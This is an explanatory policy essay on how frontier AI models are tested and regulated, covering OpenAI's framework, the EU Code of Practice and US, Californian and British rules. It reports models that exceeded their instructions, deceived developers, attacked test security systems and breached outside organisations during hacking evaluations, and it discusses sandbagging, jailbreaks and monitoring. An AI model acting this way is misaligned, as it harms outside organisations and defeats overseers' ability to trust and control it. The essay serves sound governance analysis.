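Astra's Critical rating did not block its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, with advanced hacking work at first open only to a small group of testers. By then the decision depended on different tests. On OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 36% of the time.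 Real attempts aren't independent, but the figure shows why OpenAI needs the further filters and monitoring it has behind the refusals.

OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face breach. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left it a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

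### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

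Both evaluations measure what the model tends to do, so no dangerous-capability test, however expensive, could have supplied this evidence. A model's tendencies matter more as its abilities grow. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm because it can't act on its own, because it reliably follows instructions, or because monitoring would catch it in time. The first argument is very hard to make for the successor to a model with Critical hacking ability, so evidence that the successor exceeds its instructions weakens one of the few arguments left.

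A cheap alignment test might have been enough, though. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests are the cheapest of these, and evaluators can run them on the earlier model for comparison. If the old model exceeded its instructions in 2% of runs and the new one in 6%, evaluators would need about 370 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that would cost about $3,700 per model.

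A model that recognises an alignment test will probably look safer than it is, as it would on a capability test. It might fake good behaviour, but it has little reason to fake misconduct. The bad results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore stronger evidence than GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on the traps. Good results on the same cheap tests would have given OpenAI weaker grounds for releasing GPT-6.1 than the bad results gave it for holding the model back.

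### Whether a test before release comes too late

The Hugging Face breach in July happened before any release decision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models were taking part in internal hacking evaluations, with safeguards reduced so that staff could measure their full ability. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune.

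The main argument against waiting until release to test a model is that it acquires its abilities during training, and the developer may give it tools, network access and real work long before the public sees it. Any harm it causes inside the company may therefore happen before it is tested.

The breach also raises the question of which capability level should trigger internal safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, caused harm outside OpenAI even though the company had rated it High, which is below Critical. For High models, the Preparedness Framework requires security controls during development, and protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use. Only Critical models must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whatever the release plans.

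In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI accepted that internal development and testing become riskier as models become more capable. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to stronger automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run these models, which would raise the cost of the illustrative $6,400 hacking test to about $7,700.

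In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have a structured, written argument for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release.

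Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic publicly insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. That assurance is harder to accept because Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

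METR's template addresses the timing problem by requiring a written case before a developer trains a leading model further. The developer must argue that the next round of training will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections, and an outside reviewer has to approve the case. The decision then comes early enough to prevent harm during training, but the developer has to forecast abilities the model does not yet have, which is harder than measuring existing ones. The forecasts come from scaling laws, which predict training loss well but don't reliably predict when a particular skill will appear.

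*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, questions the release deadline for the opposite reason. It objects that OpenAI has rushed evaluations to avoid delaying launch. It argues that delay is costly and usually unnecessary, so OpenAI would do better to allow a safety buffer for abilities that testing may have missed than to complete every evaluation before release.

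That is reasonable for misuse of a model that customers use through the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw the model if small-scale misuse comes first. It does not work for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, or for a model that breaks into another company's systems during training.

Cheap tests are useful earlier in development because a developer can run them on many intermediate versions of a model, which would be impossible with an eight-week laboratory trial. But testing hacking skills earlier and more often creates more opportunities for another breach like the one at Hugging Face, unless the developer secures the test environment first.

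### How far the frameworks bind a company

The same critique also faults OpenAI's thresholds. The High threshold for biology refers to meaningful help for "novice" actors, which could mean one novice in 10,000 or all of them. The High threshold for hacking refers to "automating" attacks, although models might make human hackers far more dangerous before automating anything. The required standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, doesn't specify how much assurance is enough.

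The kind of test a company needs depends on how it interprets such a threshold. If High meant helping one novice in 10,000, no affordable trial could rule it out, but if it meant helping most novices, a trial with a few dozen people in each group might be enough. OpenAI's framework allows either interpretation.

The critique also objects that OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on ability but adds no safety buffer, when testing is meant to establish an upper bound. OpenAI has since partly answered this. The May 2026 governance framework refers to "appropriate safety margins", and OpenAI took burdensome measures over Astra in August when it could not rule out Critical. It has not said how large the margins are.

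The strongest criticism concerns accountability. In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, and according to the critique, it ignored that promise. The 2025 version provides for outside testing if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so the advice in the critique is to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants. OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 show that its leaders will sometimes accept delay and cancel a launch, but not that anyone could have forced them to.

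A section on "marginal risk" gives the leadership further discretion. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The critique supports the commitment to do this openly but expresses distrust that OpenAI will keep its protections stronger.

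Outsiders also find it hard to establish who inside the company does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

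## What do governments require, and what can they do with the results?

Company frameworks such as OpenAI's leave the final decision with the company. A government can limit that discretion by making tests compulsory, requiring developers to disclose what they tested, or testing models itself. The European Union has made testing compulsory for the most capable models. California mainly requires disclosure, and the American and British governments test models when the developers agree.

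| Rules | Are tests compulsory? | What reaches the government, and when | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, but the developer chooses the tests | A report with scores, at launch or up to 15 business days later | Demand information or access, order safeguards, fine, restrict or recall |
| US federal hacking tests | No | Unpublished | No published power to act on a result |
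| White House accord | No, only a promise of outside audits | Nothing specified | No new powers |
| California's SB 53 | No, unless the developer's own framework promises them | A public report at launch, quarterly summaries on internal use, and incident reports | Seek civil penalties |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | The institute's own results, if it can get access | Publish and advise |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with rules elsewhere and identifies four recurring measures: a written safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. Governments increasingly agree that developers should assess their models, but none of the four measures is a common test that every developer runs in the same way.

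### Two levels of testing in Europe

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities. The Act doesn't list the tests, and most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing the Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

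Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Replication and automated AI research come under loss of control.

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers run lighter-touch evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose in advance. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, access for more users, an increase in computing per task, or the addition of a new tool. For example, a developer might run an automated hacking test each time training compute doubles, and again before connecting the model to the internet. If the results look worrying, the developer has to assess the model more broadly or deeply, or go straight to a full assessment.

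This resembles the cheap screens in METR's template and OpenAI's framework, where a low score can make the expensive study unnecessary. The Code, however, requires the developer to complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market, whatever the lighter tests found, although it need not repeat earlier work that is still valid. The lighter tests therefore save little money. Their main benefit is early warning, since the developer can set triggers during training, months before the model is ready for release.

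The Code doesn't specify tests or pass marks. Each developer describes and justifies its triggers in a framework. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the company approving it, so officials can see the company's plan for testing before launch. They don't automatically receive the results of the lighter tests, but they can ask for them, because signatories must keep detailed records of their evaluations.

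In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable, and if it isn't, adds safeguards and starts again. To decide, the developer must divide each of the four compulsory risks into tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Requiring measurable tiers should prevent thresholds as vague as "meaningful help for novices", but the developer still sets the tiers and the size of the margin, and decides whether to proceed.

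### What a full evaluation demands

Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests in a full assessment to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation and try to minimise sandbagging. They must also elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could, and give it tools like those its customers will use.

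The appendix gives no numbers for those attackers, but the Code's rules on protecting model weights describe one group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, that budget would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts at a hacking task, while the illustrative Cybench run used 640 for the whole test. No developer will test every task on that scale, so developers have to argue from a small test what a much larger attack could achieve, and the AI Office has to judge the argument.

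Evaluators need relevant expertise, which a doctorate or three years' work in the field would indicate. They also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length of time for most risks and methods, which is much longer than outside evaluators often get.

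Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is similar to others already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing outside tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

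The developer reports the outcome to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Under the Code, the report includes all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, how the evaluators elicited and scored the model, and any comparison with human performance. A reader could tell whether a hacking score of 30% came from one attempt or from ten.

The developer also attaches at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are too few to check it. If the model cheated in 10% of its runs, all five samples would show no cheating about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Officials would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of cheating. The office can ask for more samples, and the developer then has to provide a sufficiently large number.

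The rules on timing are weaker, because the AI Office doesn't approve models in advance and the developer only has to provide the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later. Until then, the developer provides an interim report, which must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable but can leave out the detailed test results. Officials could therefore see the scores three weeks after the public gets the model. They could still order changes to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it would be too late to recall the copies of an open-weight model.

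The developer normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also update the report if something undermines its case for safety, such as a serious incident, a large increase in the computing power available to the model, or better ways of testing it.

### Where a cheap comparison is enough

Cheap tests have the most legal weight in Appendix 2 of the Code, which covers "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer compares its new model with a reference model that either completed the full process or was on the market before the Code's publication. There must be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and the developer must know that model well. In practice, the reference model is usually one of the developer's own, since few companies can examine a competitor's weights and training.

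The new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error.
- It has no known difference, such as a new tool or weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies for one risk, its developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. METR's template allows a similar comparison.

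The benchmarks can be light, but they have to meet the Code's ordinary rules for model evaluations, which include strong elicitation. Without that requirement, a developer could qualify by giving the new model a smaller token budget than the old one.

Chance also affects this comparison. If a developer ran ten independent benchmarks on two equally able models, the new one would score at or below the old one on all ten only about once in 1,000 comparisons (0.5¹⁰), ignoring ties. The margin of error is meant to account for this, but the Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which has the opposite effect, and it gives no figure for either.

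Developers may also disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If each new model could become the reference for the next, five increases of two points would add up to ten points without anyone treating the change as material. The Code requires newer reference models to complete the full process, which should limit this. That requirement also makes the Code's comparison stricter than Reflection's argument for Beam, which relied on comparable open models being available, whether or not anyone had judged them safe.

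The Code also exempts developers from its rules on protecting a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. As open-weight models improve, the exemption covers increasingly capable models.

Small and medium-sized companies still have to test models that pose systemic risk, and the tests are no easier for them. But they can put less detail in their reports, give oversight duties to one person instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

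### Scores before and after safeguards

A single score can mislead a regulator if the report doesn't make clear whether the safeguards were on. The Code therefore requires developers to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is fully elicited.

Suppose two models each complete 2% of a set of hazardous tasks with their safeguards on. With the safeguards off, one completes 60% and the other 4%. They look equally safe as products, but the first model's safety depends almost entirely on its safeguards. If someone steals its weights, or a reliable jailbreak spreads, its completion rate could approach 60%, while the second model's would rise only to about 4% in the same situation. An official who saw only the 2% figures could not tell which company's security and monitoring deserved more attention.

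The score without safeguards isn't enough on its own either. A well-protected model would look as dangerous as an unprotected one, and developers would get no credit for better protection. For an open-weight model, though, this score matters more than the one with safeguards, because users can often remove the safeguards by training the model further.

The score with safeguards is only useful if somebody has tried to defeat them. A model can refuse every plainly worded request and still comply when a skilled attacker asks, so the Code requires tests that try to defeat the safeguards, for example by jailbreaking the model or training it further.

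Getting and sharing both figures carries risks. Attackers can use public scores from tests without safeguards to see which models are worth jailbreaking. The Code reduces this risk because developers send the full report to the AI Office and have to publish only a summary, if anything. Running tests without safeguards is also hazardous, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

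The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and require measures to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it can also restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

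The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025, and to use its formal powers if those fail. How well this works depends largely on whether the office has enough people to read the reports and run its own tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

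The first cases concern incidents during testing rather than test scores. In October 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

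The cases may depend on whether an exemption applies. The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the breaches happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers have contested the Act's reach. The opposing argument, which Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the matter, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

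Both readings have some support. The exemption protects ordinary laboratory work, which includes a hacking evaluation until it goes wrong. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems is acting in the real world, even if nobody planned the test that way. The Code also commits signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. That helps show what developers agreed to do, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law it explains.

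The outcome matters particularly for cheap tests, which are most useful during training. If the exemption covers everything before launch, the Commission can still judge a developer's final report, but it will have trouble acting against a company that ignored its own triggers during training. At that stage, the tests would depend largely on the developer's good faith.

### American tests that nobody outside can read

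President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework for advanced AI models, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order also told officials to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it.

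Unlike the compute thresholds in Europe and California, this threshold depends on what a model can do. In principle, it would cover a small, efficient model that is very good at hacking and exclude a large one that is not. Keeping the benchmark classified should also keep its tasks out of training data.

The White House finalized the tests by early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed their breaches. An official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results (Rozen, Reuters, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains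 hidden*).

There are good reasons to keep hacking tasks secret, but fewer to hide who receives the results and what follows from them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a bad score would delay a release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the government can't force a developer to take part.

The government also has voluntary agreements with major developers, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These agreements are older than the new hacking tests and cover more kinds of danger, but they too depend on the developers' consent.

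On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

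### California's duty to disclose

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research organisation. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

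The law doesn't require any particular test, but a developer that promises one in its framework has to run it, because breaking its own framework breaks the law. This gives developers a reason to promise little. A promise to run "appropriate evaluations" is much easier to keep than a promise to make ten attempts at each of 40 tasks.

California officials also get information between model launches. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries to regulators and mandatory incident reports. The quarterly summaries cover risks from models that a company uses internally, so the state can learn about a dangerous model before its public release. But the summaries don't have to include the scores or transcripts that officials would need to check them.

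California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can also count, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face breach, so it would probably not qualify as a loss of control in California. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

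The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement may be limited to fairly egregious cases because the law has no robust requirement for third-party verification. A developer's framework must address outside assessments, but the developer need not commission any. When only the company that ran a test reports on it, officials can spot a missing report more easily than a misleading one.

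The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), written by a large group of researchers, is a guide to carrying out the law. It defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

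The guide identifies several choices that will determine how well this works, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations able to evaluate models, make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. For test results, strengthening evaluators seems the most urgent, because without them the state has few ways to verify what companies report. People who can do this work are scarce. Since working on the guide, one contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI.

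### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the deepest technical expertise of any government body in this field, but no legal power to demand access to a model, set a threshold or stop a release. It can test closed models before launch only if the developer allows it, and the developer decides how long it has to test them. It can give its findings to the developer and to ministers, and publish some of them.

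AISI can test an open-weight model after release without anyone's permission, as it and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Its access is therefore best for models that nobody can recall. Its published results are still useful to regulators with more power and fewer specialists. The Commission, for example, could use AISI's work on token budgets to question a developer whose hacking tests stopped at 10 million tokens.

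### Who does the testing

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels that evaluators, companies and policymakers could use to describe outside access to a model. At AL1, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, and they get minimal information about the model. AL2 gives them partial access to the model's workings and substantial information about it. AL3 gives them full access, including the weights, and comprehensive information.

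A regulator can use these labels to judge how strongly a low score suggests that a model lacks a capability. At AL1, evaluators may be unable to tell a refusal from inability, and they can't do the further training that restored the sandbagging models' performance in Taylor and colleagues' contest. The same low score is better evidence at AL3. The Code requires "adequate" access, which depends on the risk and the test and can include a model's internal activations and a version with few safeguards.

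Companies can limit the risk of leaks from deeper access by having evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic brought in six people from METR and gave them access much like that of employees, as it described in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

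Embedded evaluators can test a model during training and look at evidence that no benchmark captures, such as how much research the company has handed over to AI.

The main objection is that the company still sets the terms. Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a public authority that can act on their findings, and METR does not. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for future access also has a reason to avoid conflict with it, as Chan's comments to Axios suggest. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Whether someone who works on the company's premises and systems meets that definition may depend on the contract.

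Readers also have to take some of the evidence on trust when a report is redacted, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic was. A government could reduce this problem by getting the full version. In Europe, the AI Office receives the developer's own report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. But outside evaluators' reports are subject to existing confidentiality agreements, so the office may not automatically see everything an embedded evaluator saw.

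The Code gives firmer protection to outsiders who study a model after its release. Companies can't normally block or delay publication of the outsiders' findings for more than 30 business days, and can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Similar terms for embedded evaluators would make their independence more credible.

### The argument over a standard set of tests

Neither Europe nor California requires every developer to run the same tests. Even a complete report under the Code describes tests the developer chose and ran with its own prompts, budget and scoring. The main argument for requiring a small common set of tests is that officials could then compare results across developers.

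A common set of tests would also stop a company from running several and emphasising the one on which its model looked safest. Regulators with small staffs could learn a few tests well instead of working out a new set for every report, and small developers would not have to design their own. A handful of automated tests would cost a frontier developer little.

The burden could grow, though, because laws change slowly and tests quickly stop being informative. Developers might spend years running tests that every model passes. If Europe, several American states and other countries each chose different tests, companies would repeat much of the work and produce little new evidence. Irregular's condition that a compulsory test be informative would rule out many benchmarks within a year or two of publication.

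Gaming is a more serious problem. A developer that wants a low score and knows the questions could train its model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. Keeping the tasks secret, as the American classified benchmark does, makes this harder but prevents outsiders from checking the tasks' quality. A regulator with the right to examine the model, such as the Commission, could check suspicious scores by briefly training the model on correct answers or giving it new questions.

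Officials might also take a pass as proof of safety, even though a short list of tests would miss some dangers. Companies could treat the list as the limit of their responsibility. A developer that had passed every required test would have a strong argument against an official who wanted to delay its model on other grounds.

These objections apply much more strongly to a standard set of tests used as a pass mark than to one used as a minimum. Developers could report their scores on the common tests alongside results from their own, more demanding ones, and a low score would not exempt anyone from a full assessment. This would preserve most of the benefit of comparison and reduce, though not remove, the incentive to game the tests.

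Somebody would still have to keep the set up to date, and a technical body such as AISI or CAISI could probably do that faster than a legislature. Even a technical body would have to work quickly, because models solved AISI's simulated networks so soon.
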